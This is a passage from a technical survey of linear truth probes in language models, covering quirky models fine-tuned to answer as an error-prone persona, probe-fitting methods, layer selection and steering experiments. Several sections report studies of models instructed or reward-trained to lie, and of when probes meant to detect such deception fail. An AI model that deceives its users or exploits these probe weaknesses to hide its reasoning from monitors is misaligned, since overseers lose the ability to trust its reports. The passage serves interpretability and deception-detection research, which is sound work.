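Some representations of truth also change with the role a model plays. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B that reversed after a few exchanges in which the user declared an "opposite day". They suspected that it had tracked which answer was appropriate, so they retrained the probe with opposite-day prompts included. The new direction still worked for general science questions during other conversations. But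 it reversed for questions about chatbot consciousness after they replayed a conversation in which a chatbot claims to be conscious, so varying one persona cue in training had not protected the probe against another.

This looks like context-dependent knowledge, though the refitted probe may still have been a mixture that one kind of prompt couldn't separate. Other role-play leaves the truth largely in place, as the Chameleon hypothesis predicts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures moved the figures' false beliefs only 5% of the way from "false" to "true" on a truth probe.

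### Room for more personas

It is easier to imagine a model representing a persona's knowledge regardless of context when there are two personas than when there are thousands. Mallen and colleagues consider it implausible that, in most contexts, an ordinary language model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows. Their quirky models learned only two sets of answers to one kind of question, and these answers didn't have to compete for space with large amounts of other knowledge during fine-tuning.

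In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions a layer needs to store *m* linear features if at most *k* are active at once. About *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough for linear probes to read them all, and nearly that many are necessary. A model can therefore store a vast number of features if most are inactive at any moment, but doubling the number that can be active together roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

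Separate patterns that activate only for their own persona take up little room by this measure. Storing every persona's answer in every prompt takes up a lot, because all of the answers are active together. If *N* personas can disagree in every combination, there are 2^*N* possible sets of answers to a question, and *N* linear probes can distinguish them all only in a layer with at least *N* dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions per layer, so 4,096 such personas would need them all. Real people agree about most things, so their answers would need fewer dimensions, but the model would also have to work out each person's answer before storing it.

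Two personas take up a negligible part of such a layer, so finding both answers in a quirky model wouldn't show that a model trained on text by millions of people keeps all of their answers available. Mallen and colleagues suggest measuring this "persona capacity" by varying how many personas the fine-tuning data contains and how often each one appears.

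## Whether truth probes carry over to the mistaken persona

The training labels don't determine whether a probe trained on Alice's prompts tracks the truth or the model's output, so the fitting method and the choice of layer can determine how the probe behaves on Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues compared seven methods for fitting a linear probe, using each at every layer of their quirky models. Most of the probes from the middle layers still favored the correct answer on Bob's prompts.

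### Three probes on a single prompt

Three of the methods use labels and read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the probe gives the correct labels a high probability, with a small penalty on large weights. Difference in means needs no such search, since its weights are simply the gap between the average activations for true and false statements. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the same gap but corrects for the way activations vary together within each group. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for true and false statements, and the covariance matrix Σ records the variation within the groups, the weights are

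difference in means: *w* = μ₁ − μ₀

LDA: *w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

For example, a layer might have two activations that average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Difference in means gives the weights (2, 0), so the second activation doesn't affect the score. But if both activations have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each group, perhaps because both rise with longer questions, LDA gives weights proportional to (1, −0.8). Subtracting part of the second activation cancels some of the noise in the first, which widens the gap between the average true and false scores from 2 standard deviations to 3.3.

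LDA's advantage depends on the noise being correlated in the same way in new prompts. If the correlation disappears when Bob is in the prompt, LDA's gap falls to 1.6 standard deviations, while the simpler probe's gap stays at 2. A method that fits Alice's prompts more closely can therefore transfer worse.

### Four probes on contrast pairs

The other four methods use contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt with opposite answers appended. For "25 + 37 = 62", one copy ends in "True" and the other in "False", so exactly one is correct. The probe reads the activations at the appended answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used such pairs in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to look for truth without labels.

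The two copies differ most obviously in the answer word. Burns and colleagues reduced its influence by subtracting the average activations for all copies ending in the same word. Mallen and colleagues used a stronger procedure that removes everything a linear probe could use to tell which word came last.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) then fits a probe that gives each copy a probability of being correct, *p*⁺ for the "True" copy and *p*⁻ for the "False" one. It minimizes the average over all pairs of

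(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term on the right penalizes uncertain outputs, since a probe that always outputs 0.5 would be perfectly consistent. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method calculates the probability of "True" by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 for the first pair. The search can end in different places depending on its random starting point, so Mallen and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

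The confidence term accounts for much of the probes' accuracy. Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term in turn on Llama 2 7B in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. On three sets of simple statements, probes with only the confidence term averaged 96% to 100% accuracy, while probes with only the consistency term averaged 64% to 70%. The confidence term pushes a probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot, and truth was one of those directions in these datasets.

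Contrastive Representation Clustering (CRC), also from Burns and colleagues, subtracts the activations of one copy from those of the other and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. Pairs for which "True" is correct should lie toward one end of this direction and the rest toward the other. The method fails if something else varies more than truth does. For statements about cities, Schouten and Bloem found that CRC was 99% accurate at the answer word but only 51% accurate at the period after it, where CCS still reached 98%.

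CCS and CRC each find a direction but don't determine which end means "true". Replacing every probability *p* with 1 − *p* in a consistent CCS probe, for example, leaves its loss unchanged. Mallen and colleagues resolved this sign ambiguity with labeled examples from the prompts used for training, reversing any probe whose AUROC was below 0.5. Both methods therefore need a few labels, but only to choose the sign of the direction.

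The last two methods concatenate the activations of both copies and apply logistic regression or difference in means with labels. This allows a fairer comparison with CCS and CRC, which use different activations from the single-prompt probes. Mallen and colleagues urge caution about all four contrast-pair methods, because the models were fine-tuned to produce an answer but not on any text that follows one. Probing after an answer may also have an advantage, because the model no longer has to prepare its own, which could leave less of its output there for a probe to pick up.

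### Choosing a layer

With one probe per layer, a researcher needs a way to choose among them without knowing the correct answers to Bob's questions. Mallen and colleagues proposed the Earliest Informative Layer rule, which uses only held-out examples of the kind the probe was trained on. A layer *l* counts as informative if

AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5),

where AUROC_max is the best value at any layer. The rule selects the first layer that meets this condition. If the best layer reaches 0.98, for instance, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.956, and a layer 10 probe that scores 0.96 is preferred to a layer 25 probe that scores 0.98. If no layer is informative, which happens only when every probe does worse than guessing, the rule falls back on the middle layer.

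The rule sacrifices a little accuracy on Alice's prompts to avoid the last layers, where the model prepares its output. Mallen and colleagues introduced it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better in these same models. Their results therefore show how well the probes can do at a sensible layer, but don't independently test the rule.

### Performance gap recovered

A raw AUROC is hard to judge here because Bob is often right. Across the datasets, a score that follows Bob's answers has an AUROC of about 0.53 against the truth, and even a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts falls short of 1. Mallen and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling that a probe covers:

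PGR = (AUROC_probe − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor).

The floor comes from a last-layer probe trained on Bob's labels with Bob in the prompt, and the ceiling comes from one trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt. Both probes are tested against the truth. Mallen and colleagues used probes rather than the model's own answers because some models had not fully learned to separate the personas, but they say the results are similar either way.

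On Bob's hard questions, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. This gives

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76.

The reported value is 0.75, and the difference comes from rounding. A PGR of 0.75 means that the probe closes three-quarters of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's, not that it corrects three-quarters of Bob's mistakes. With an AUROC of 0.79, the probe still ranks a random false statement above a random true one about a fifth of the time.

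### From Alice to Bob

The table gives the average PGR for two tests. In the first, the probe trains on Alice's questions of any difficulty and is tested on Bob's. In the second, it trains only on Alice's easy questions and is tested on Bob's hard ones. The averages leave out the population dataset, where the answer to all of Alice's easy questions is yes.

| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
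|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference in means | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| LDA | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| CRC | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |

All seven methods recovered most of the gap when only the persona changed, and more than half when the questions were also harder. These averages include questions that Bob gets right, so Mallen and colleagues also checked only the examples where Alice and Bob disagree. On these, the predictions of probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly matched the correct answer, while the model's output matched Bob's. The result fits the hypotheses in which the truth stays readable whichever persona is in the prompt.

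Adding harder questions lowered PGR by 0.12 to 0.14 for most methods. The drop was only 0.07 for single-prompt difference in means, which matches the expectation that a simpler fit is less affected by changes in the data. However, that method started with a lower score, and logistic regression on contrast pairs scored higher in both tests.

Mallen and colleagues also trained a probe on correct labels with Bob in the prompt, to see how much of the truth a probe could recover. It reached a PGR of 0.984 at the last layer, with an AUROC of 0.862 compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts. Learning to answer as Bob had therefore removed almost none of the information a linear probe could use, and the shortfall in the transfer tests comes mainly from probes that point in a slightly wrong direction. A supervisor who can't check Bob's questions couldn't train this probe, so its score only shows what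 is possible.

### Differences between datasets

The averages conceal a wide spread. These are the results for logistic regression on contrast pairs, the best method overall:

| Dataset | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| NLI | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| SciQ | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Addition | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Subtraction | 0.94 | 0.49 |
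| Multiplication | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Modular addition | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Squaring | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Capitals | 1.10 | −1.03 |
| Authors | 1.54 | −2.76 |

The PGRs for capitals and authors don't meaningfully measure the share of the gap recovered, because the models barely learned Bob's mistakes and left almost no gap. On capitals, the floor for hard questions is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93, so PGR divides every difference from the floor by 0.04. CCS has a PGR of −6.68 there, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, a poor result but not an absurd one. On authors, the floor and ceiling both round to 0.64, and the PGR ranges from 5.38 for difference in means to −19.47 for CRC. Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs over datasets before computing the overall ratio, which keeps these two datasets from dominating the result.

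A probe can also have a fairly high PGR but a low AUROC. On modular addition, the floor is 0.48 and the ceiling only 0.60, so a PGR of 0.73 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. The models had hardly learned modular addition even for Alice, so there was little for the probe to recover.

The hemisphere, sentiment and NLI results matter most for whether a model keeps track of the truth while imitating someone else, because Bob's rules for those datasets don't build on the correct answer, as his arithmetic rules do. He judges a review by looking for any of 2,000 positive words, and he decides whether one sentence follows from another by checking for words such as "not" or "never". Yet the probes recovered about nine-tenths of the gap between floor and ceiling in all three datasets. For hemisphere, where the rounded floor and ceiling are 0.53 and 0.87, that is an AUROC of about 0.84.

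The hemisphere result is weaker evidence about harder questions, because difficulty there depends on a city's population, which did not predict how well the models answered. In SciQ, much of the drop in PGR from 0.77 to 0.40 may come from the reversal of the correct labels between easy and hard questions rather than from difficulty. The drop in subtraction, from 0.94 to 0.49, has no such obvious alternative explanation.

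### Middle and late layers

Probes detected little information about the answer in the early layers of the quirky models. Logistic regression probes from the middle layers tended to track the truth whether the prompt named Alice or Bob. In later layers, transfer became less predictable, and some probes tracked the model's answers for Bob even though they had been just as accurate for Alice. This pattern makes sense if the truth is the stronger signal in the middle layers and the model's upcoming answer is stronger near the end.

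Burns and colleagues had seen a similar contrast in UnifiedQA, a model with an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer. When they put wrongly answered questions before each new one, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS probes on the encoder barely changed, going from 82.1% to 83.8%, but the accuracy of probes on the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The wrong answers may not have caused the drop, since the results were much the same when the preceding questions had correct answers. The unfamiliar prompt alone might have lowered accuracy.

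The reversal can appear before the last layers. In one version of Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, Llama-3.1-8B learned through rewards to lie to every rival. A truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.000 on rival trials at layers 18 to 21 of 32, and 0.056 at the last layer. The Earliest Informative Layer rule would probably have avoided this, because ally-fitted probes read the secret bit perfectly at earlier layers.

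The same rule would choose a bad layer for negated statements. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements, and these probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. The rule would therefore select a layer around layer 4, which is among the layers where the probes got negated statements backward. So using an early layer guards against a probe that tracks the model's output, but not against one that tracks the statement's wording, and we can't tell from accuracy on the training prompts which problem applies.

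### Probes that use no labels

CCS and CRC were weaker than logistic regression on average, but Mallen and colleagues found that they rarely followed the model's output. A labeled probe could score almost perfectly on Alice's easy questions and still fail on Bob's hard ones, depending on the layer. For CCS and CRC, a good score on Alice's questions reliably indicated a good score on Bob's, which is useful because a developer can check only the score on Alice's.

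CCS and CRC did worse when they were also trained on questions nobody can check, which they can use because they need no labels. When Mallen and colleagues trained the methods on all the questions from both personas, PGR on Bob's hard questions fell from 0.54 to 0.15 for CCS and from 0.54 to 0.36 for CRC. They concluded that the methods benefit from their tendency to settle on directions that don't change with the persona, not from being unsupervised as such, and suggested building that tendency into a probe that uses labels.

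One likely reason for the drop is that a direction tracking the current persona's answer can satisfy the CCS loss as well as one tracking the truth, since Bob also accepts exactly one of "True" and "False" for every question. The two directions agree on Alice's prompts. They can differ on Bob's, and when his prompts are included in the training data, CCS may find either direction because the loss doesn't favor the one that tracks the truth.

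Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness more broadly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B math problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. With the remark added, CCS, several prompting methods and a version of CRC became less accurate. Most methods sorted statements checked by the fact-checking website PolitiFact by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were true. A probe trained on labels from an easier task, comparing numbers, also did worse on the altered datasets.

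CCS has also been less accurate than newer methods that use no labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for a logically consistent set of answers that the model can predict from one another. The algorithm was 90.9% accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS at its best layer. But that comparison used ordinary models rather than models trained to repeat someone's mistakes.

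### Full fine-tuning, prompt wording and scale

To check how far the results depend on LoRA, Mallen and colleagues repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, on all the models except Pythia 12B. The PGR of the best method fell from 0.76 to 0.69, and that of single-prompt difference in means fell from 0.68 to 0.57. CCS improved slightly, from 0.53 to 0.58. The floors and ceilings barely changed, so the fully fine-tuned models had learned Bob's mistakes about equally well. Probes could still recover most of the truth, though full fine-tuning made this somewhat harder.

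In the main experiments, every question in a dataset followed a single template. Mallen and colleagues also trained versions of Mistral 7B on a mixture of ten or more templates that differed in style and grammar. With the mixture, the average PGR over all methods dropped from 0.63 to 0.41. Mallen and colleagues concluded that varied wording makes the truth harder to extract linearly.

Nearly all of the loss in going from a single template to the mixture came from CCS, which fell from 0.67 to −0.01, and CRC, which fell from 0.59 to 0.06. The average for the five methods that use labels barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.74. Varied wording presumably makes the activations differ in many new ways, and methods that look for large variation can pick out one of these differences instead of truth.

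A third arrangement placed the varied text inside a fixed frame that ended with the question of whether the statement was factually correct. This brought CCS back to 0.52 and CRC to 0.64, but it lowered logistic regression on contrast pairs to 0.65, from 0.87 with a single template. All these figures come from one base model, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Probes also generally transferred better in more capable base models, as measured by PGR on Bob's hard questions. The eight models ranged from Pythia 410M to Pythia 12B and included Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B reached 0.87 with the best method, compared with the average of 0.75. This is encouraging for using probes on stronger systems, but all eight models are small by current standards, and none could produce answers that people would struggle to check.

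### Later uses of the quirky models

Mallen and colleagues also used the quirky models to test mechanistic anomaly detection, which gives a warning instead of an answer. For each question, they listed the probe scores from every layer and measured how far this list was from the lists for Alice's easy questions. With the best probes, this distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of about 0.95.

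That figure partly reflects how easy it is to detect a single fixed name. When Johnston and colleagues rebuilt the datasets with many names for each persona, detection became harder on nearly every dataset they compared. Detectors that could also learn from unlabeled test questions reached a best average of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The Mistral detector did almost as well on questions where the personas agree (0.926) as on those where they disagree (0.964), so it seems to detect that the model is answering as Bob, whether or not the answer is wrong. These experiments tested warnings rather than truth probes, so they neither confirm nor contradict the PGR results.

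*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) appears to be a more direct follow-up. It reports 83.1% accuracy on "Quirky LM" with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 76.8% for CCS. However, it describes a benchmark of 1,200 factual questions, while the original has twelve datasets, five of them arithmetic, and many contain thousands of questions. It also credits CCS to Mallen and colleagues instead of Burns and colleagues. More seriously, its algorithm takes the correct answer as an input and looks for features that make the model more likely to give that answer. This can't show how to extract an answer nobody knows, and the reported accuracy does not replicate the original results.

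### Models told to lie

A prompt can also make a model give false answers without fine-tuning. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked two chat models to judge factual statements under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of plain statements correctly when told to be honest and 10% when told to deceive. Linear probes could predict the model's answer from its activations under all three instructions, most accurately around layer 14.

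Long and colleagues take this to mean that a single boundary in the middle of the network predicts the answer under every instruction, so that the factual signal survives and only later layers change the answer. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they trained a separate probe for each instruction and trained the deceptive one to predict the reversed answer. A reversed label contains the same information as the truth, so the probe's success shows that the truth is linearly readable while the model lies. It doesn't show that the boundary is the same as when the model is honest, since the honest and deceptive probes could have entirely different weights and both be accurate.

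Another of their measurements suggests that the change begins well before the model's last layers. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Llama's features shifted most sharply between honest and deceptive instructions around layers 10 to 16, which include the layers where the probes worked best. The features barely shifted between honest and neutral instructions.

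To test whether the same direction works for both honesty and lying, a researcher has to keep the probe fixed while changing the instruction. Jayabahu did this in a comparison of probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using 14 prompt variants. The probe fitted under one reference prompt predicted the true bit on rival trials with an AUROC of at least 0.875 for every variant. Refitting the probe for each variant could have made it seem that some prompts reversed the representation of truth.

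A fixed probe can also fail when the task changes. Jayabahu fitted a probe to a Gemma-2-9B model trained with rewards, using prompts that stated the bit. When the model had to infer the bit instead, that probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, though a probe refitted on the new task reached 1.000.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same mix of success and failure across kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements worked well on the other four, but worked on only some of the earlier tests of honesty. A probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, much as the probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts recovered nearly the whole gap.

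In the same experiments, truth probes transferred better between ordinary statements and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in base models than in chat models. The quirky models are base models with a little extra training, so probes may transfer more easily from Alice to Bob in them than in a fully trained commercial assistant.

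## Whether the model uses the truth a probe can read

When a quirky model answers as Bob, a probe may read the correct answer from its activations for one of three reasons. The activations may contain only the information needed to compute the answer, and the probe does the computation. The model may have computed the answer but not used it. Or the model's later layers may use the answer to produce the output.

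### Decodable, computed and used

Suppose a layer stores the latitudes of London and Toronto along two directions. A linear probe can subtract one from the other, and the sign of the result shows which city lies farther north, even if the model never compared the latitudes. The truth is then decodable, and a researcher can confirm this by testing the probe on fresh examples.

To show that the model computed the answer, the researcher must rule out that the probe computed it instead. One way is to use a probe too simple to solve the problem. Another is to compare layers. If a probe can read the information needed to compute the answer in early layers, but the answer itself only in later ones, the layers in between probably computed it.

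To show that the model uses the answer, the researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets out three conditions for saying that a network represents something, and the evidence for each. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information. If removing the information makes the network perform worse, the network was using it. If pushing the activations toward the correct value improves performance, the activations can misrepresent the world, and the network makes mistakes when they do. In one grammar experiment of this last kind, correcting a network's activations for singular and plural improved its accuracy.

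How much a probe could do by itself depends on the question. For a hemisphere question, it needs only the city's latitude and a cutoff at the equator. For addition, it must detect whether the proposed sum equals the correct one. Proposals of 52, 62 and 72 for 25 + 37 differ from the correct sum by −10, 0 and 10, and no single cutoff separates 0 from both −10 and 10. If a layer held only the two numbers and the proposed sum, each along its own direction, a linear probe would fail. Success on addition therefore requires some nonlinear step inside the network, though such steps can arise without any training, as in Kutluozen and colleagues' random networks.

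### Random probes and early layers

Mallen and colleagues included a baseline probe that could learn almost nothing from the labels. They drew its weights at random, used labels from Alice's easy questions only to decide which sign of its output meant "true", and tested it on Bob's hard questions. They collected ten million scores this way. The idea came from Fabien Roger's earlier finding that some random probes score well once their sign is chosen.

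If truth were one faint direction among thousands, random probes would hardly ever work. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in each, and true and false statements lie three standard deviations apart along one direction. A probe along that direction would have an AUROC of 0.98. A random direction typically overlaps with it by about 1/64, which would shrink the gap to 0.05 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.51. Even the best of ten million random probes would reach only about 0.57.

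Mallen and colleagues instead found that reasonably accurate random probes were "somewhat common". On Bob's prompts, some matched the truth and others matched Bob's answers. The activations must therefore vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and the two sets of answers, or features correlated with them, must account for a noticeable part of that variation. Since a random probe can't have learned to add, its accuracy is some evidence that the network itself produces the answers. A trained probe's success is also less remarkable, because many directions would have worked to some degree.

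In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B 800 three-digit additions, balanced so that the model got the first digit of the sum wrong about half the time. They compared how well probes at different layers could predict the correct first digit from the model's activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. In the last layers, several kinds of probe were more than 90% accurate. A probe that only predicted the model's upcoming answer would have been right about half the time, so these probes must have found the correct digit in at least about 80% of the cases where the model was about to get it wrong.

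The probes might have read the two numbers and added them. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes. At layer 5, these probes recovered the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If they could add the numbers themselves, they should also have predicted the sum at that layer, but they predicted it accurately only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes weren't simply doing the arithmetic, but they don't claim that the model stores a clean copy of the correct sum. They think the probes more likely refine partial, noisy information about the result.

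That caution seems right. The probes may have failed at layer 5 because 560 training examples were too few to learn addition from the digits in that form. Deeper layers could also rearrange the numbers so that they are easier to add, without themselves finishing the sum.

Jayabahu made a similar comparison in the game of allies and rivals. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could read the bit by layer 4 when the prompt stated it, but only after layer 16 when the model had to infer it. In one prompt that required inference, queue P held 74 items, queue Q held 21, and the bit was 1 if P held fewer. The bit depended on which queue was longer and on whether the rule used "fewer" or "more", and no weighted sum of those two facts determines it. The delay therefore suggests that the model worked out the bit in its middle layers. A probe fitted on two of the four question templates also transferred to the other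 two, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onward.

### Reflecting the activations

These results concern what the model computes. To find out whether its output depends on a probe's direction, Mallen and colleagues altered the activations partway through the network. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, *μ* their average over the probe's training examples and *w* the probe's weights, scaled to length 1. They replaced *h* with

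*h*′ = *h* − 2⟨*h* − *μ*, *w*⟩*w*.

The inner product ⟨*h* − *μ*, *w*⟩ is the distance of *h* from the average *μ* along the probe's direction *w*. Subtracting that distance once along *w* would bring *h* level with the average. Subtracting it twice moves *h* equally far to the other side, which reflects it across the plane through *μ* perpendicular to *w*. The probe's score moves to the opposite side of its average, and everything perpendicular to *w* stays the same. The later layers then continue from the altered activations.

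The effect of a reflection depends on which probe supplies the direction. In the earlier example, two activations averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, so the overall average is (2, 1) if both kinds are equally common. Reflecting (3, 1) along the difference-in-means direction gives (1, 1), the average for false statements. Reflecting it along the LDA direction, (1, −0.8), gives about (1.78, 1.98). The first activation moves 61% as far as it did with difference-in-means, and the second also changes, even though its average is the same for true and false statements.

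Mallen and colleagues tried this reflection at each layer on sets of 300 examples and compared the model's output on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels. Difference-in-means directions affected the output far more than directions from logistic regression or LDA. In the early layers, reflection made the output close to random regardless of which method supplied the direction. In the middle layers, where difference-in-means probes transferred best, the effect was relatively small.

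They suggest that the direction may matter in the middle layers even though intervening there gives little control over the output. A reflection can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the resulting errors may grow as they pass through the remaining layers. An intervention in the middle leaves more layers in which the errors can grow than one near the end.

The result could also be weak because the model doesn't use the direction. Controls could distinguish the two explanations, such as a reflection of similar size along a random direction, or the same reflection on Alice's prompts, where the truth should determine the output.

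It is also unclear whether a successful reflection should change Bob's answers. Bob judges hemispheres by longitude. If the probe's direction carries the truth and the model applies Bob's rule separately, reversing the truth should leave his answers unchanged, so a small effect would be expected. If the direction carries Bob's answer, a small effect would mean that the later layers get that answer from somewhere else.

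Mallen and colleagues left a more specific experiment for future work, which is to intervene on Alice's representations while Bob is in the prompt. This could help test the Chameleon hypothesis. In the earlier toy model of it, the output for Bob is the truth, *t*, plus an adjustment of *b* − *t* toward Bob's answer, *b*. Suppose an intervention reverses *t* after the model has computed the adjustment. The output becomes

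−*t* + (*b* − *t*) = *b* − 2*t*.

When Bob is right, *b* equals *t*, so the output becomes −*b* and his answer flips. When he is wrong, *b* equals −*t*, so the output becomes 3*b* and his answer gets stronger. A model that stores both answers and selects one would show neither change. Researchers could look for this difference in the quirky models by scoring the questions where the personas agree separately from those where they disagree.

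Despite these uncertainties, the intervention may help explain why difference in means lost less performance than most other methods when questions became harder. Some statisticians have argued that predictors based on the causes of an outcome hold up better under new conditions than predictors that are only correlated with it. If the difference-in-means direction is closer to what the model uses, a probe built on it should also hold up better.

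### Directions that read well and steer badly

A model may use the truth even if an intervention along a probe's direction fails to change its answers. In Jayabahu's game, a model that lies to every rival must use the secret bit, because the lie is the opposite of that bit. Jayabahu took the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B that lied every time and pushed its activations along the direction of the probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, by up to 1.35 times their typical size. At most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful. The probe may have read a copy of the bit that the later layers didn't use, or the model may already have computed its answer.

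Steering with a less accurate probe can even change a model's answers more. Jayabahu instead told a model to lie and measured how often it truthfully reported a bit of 1 to rivals. Adding the accurate probe's direction moved this rate only between 37% and 52%. Adding the direction of a probe fitted on ally trials alone, whose output tends to match the prescribed answer in late layers, moved it between 16% and 93%. However, Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, which may simply have biased the model toward one answer.

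In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed a truth direction instead of adding one. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively and found a direction at layer 20 that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing it changed 18% of the answers, so the output depended on it to some extent.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked the features in two lists, one by how closely they aligned with the probe and the other by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both lists. Removing 16 features that appeared on longer versions of both lists changed 12% of the answers. Removing the 16 most aligned with the probe changed about 6%, and removing 16 random features changed less than 1%.

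These changes didn't make the model truthful. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features evidently push the model toward saying "true" rather than indicating which statements are true. The model also didn't deceive reliably, since 40% of its answers were correct before the removal even though it had been instructed to deceive.

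Removing a probe's direction had even less effect in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026). On 25 prompts where Minerva-7B gave a false answer, removing that direction never restored the correct one. Removing the direction associated with the false word restored it 11 times. The probes detected falsehood best about a third of the way through the network, well before the layers where the directions were removed, so the model may have used the information before those layers.

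*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that shifting the activations along most truth directions made the model favor correct answers slightly more, mainly on questions where it already preferred the correct answer. The shift had almost no effect when the model preferred the wrong answer, which is when a developer would most want it to help.

### Whether Bob's mistake needs the truth

The quirky datasets offer another way to approach the question, because only some of Bob's rules start from the correct answer. If probes can find the truth only because the model needs it to work out Bob's answer, they should do better where his rule depends on it. These are the PGRs, or shares of the gap between floor and ceiling, that Mallen and colleagues report for logistic regression on contrast pairs, trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones:

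| Dataset | What Bob goes by | Does his rule need the correct answer? | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The correct sum with its first digit raised by one | Yes | 0.81 |
| Subtraction | The correct difference with its first digit raised by one | Yes | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere | The city's longitude | No | 0.92 |
| Sentiment | Whether the review contains a listed positive word | No | 0.92 |
| Inference | Whether the second sentence contains a negation | No | 0.86 |

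The probes did at least as well on the datasets where Bob can ignore the truth as on the others. They scored lowest on subtraction, because of the move to harder questions rather than the change of persona. Across these datasets, the truth doesn't seem to stay readable only as a by-product of working out Bob's mistake.

Even in addition, where the model needs the correct sum to work out Bob's, it doesn't have to judge whether the proposed sum is correct. The probe learned to read that judgment, so the model must also have compared the proposed sum with the correct one, or come close enough for the probe to finish the comparison.

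The model may judge the sum before it reaches the name, because the name comes last in the main arithmetic prompts, as in "25 + 37 = 72. Bob:". A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, and its activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. Its activations on the equation are therefore identical for Alice and Bob. The model may then carry its judgment forward to later tokens, where the probe finds it.

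In the hemisphere, sentiment and inference prompts, the name comes first, so the model could apply Bob's rule from the start and never work out the correct answer. The probes still worked very well on these prompts, which is the best evidence in the original experiments that the model represents the truth even when it doesn't need it to give Bob's answer. It may be simpler for the model to process every question the same way than to switch off part of the computation for Bob.

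The results on each of these datasets have simpler explanations. A model may recall a city's whole location whenever the name appears, in which case the probe only has to check the latitude. A review's general tone may be present in the activations because it helps the model predict the next word, whether or not the model judges the review. The results show that the information survives, but not that the model works out Alice's answer while answering as Bob. Bob's rule doesn't need the truth in these datasets, so the cases where its survival is most informative are also those where the model's answers as Bob are least likely to depend on it.

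### Fine-tuning fingerprints and familiar wording

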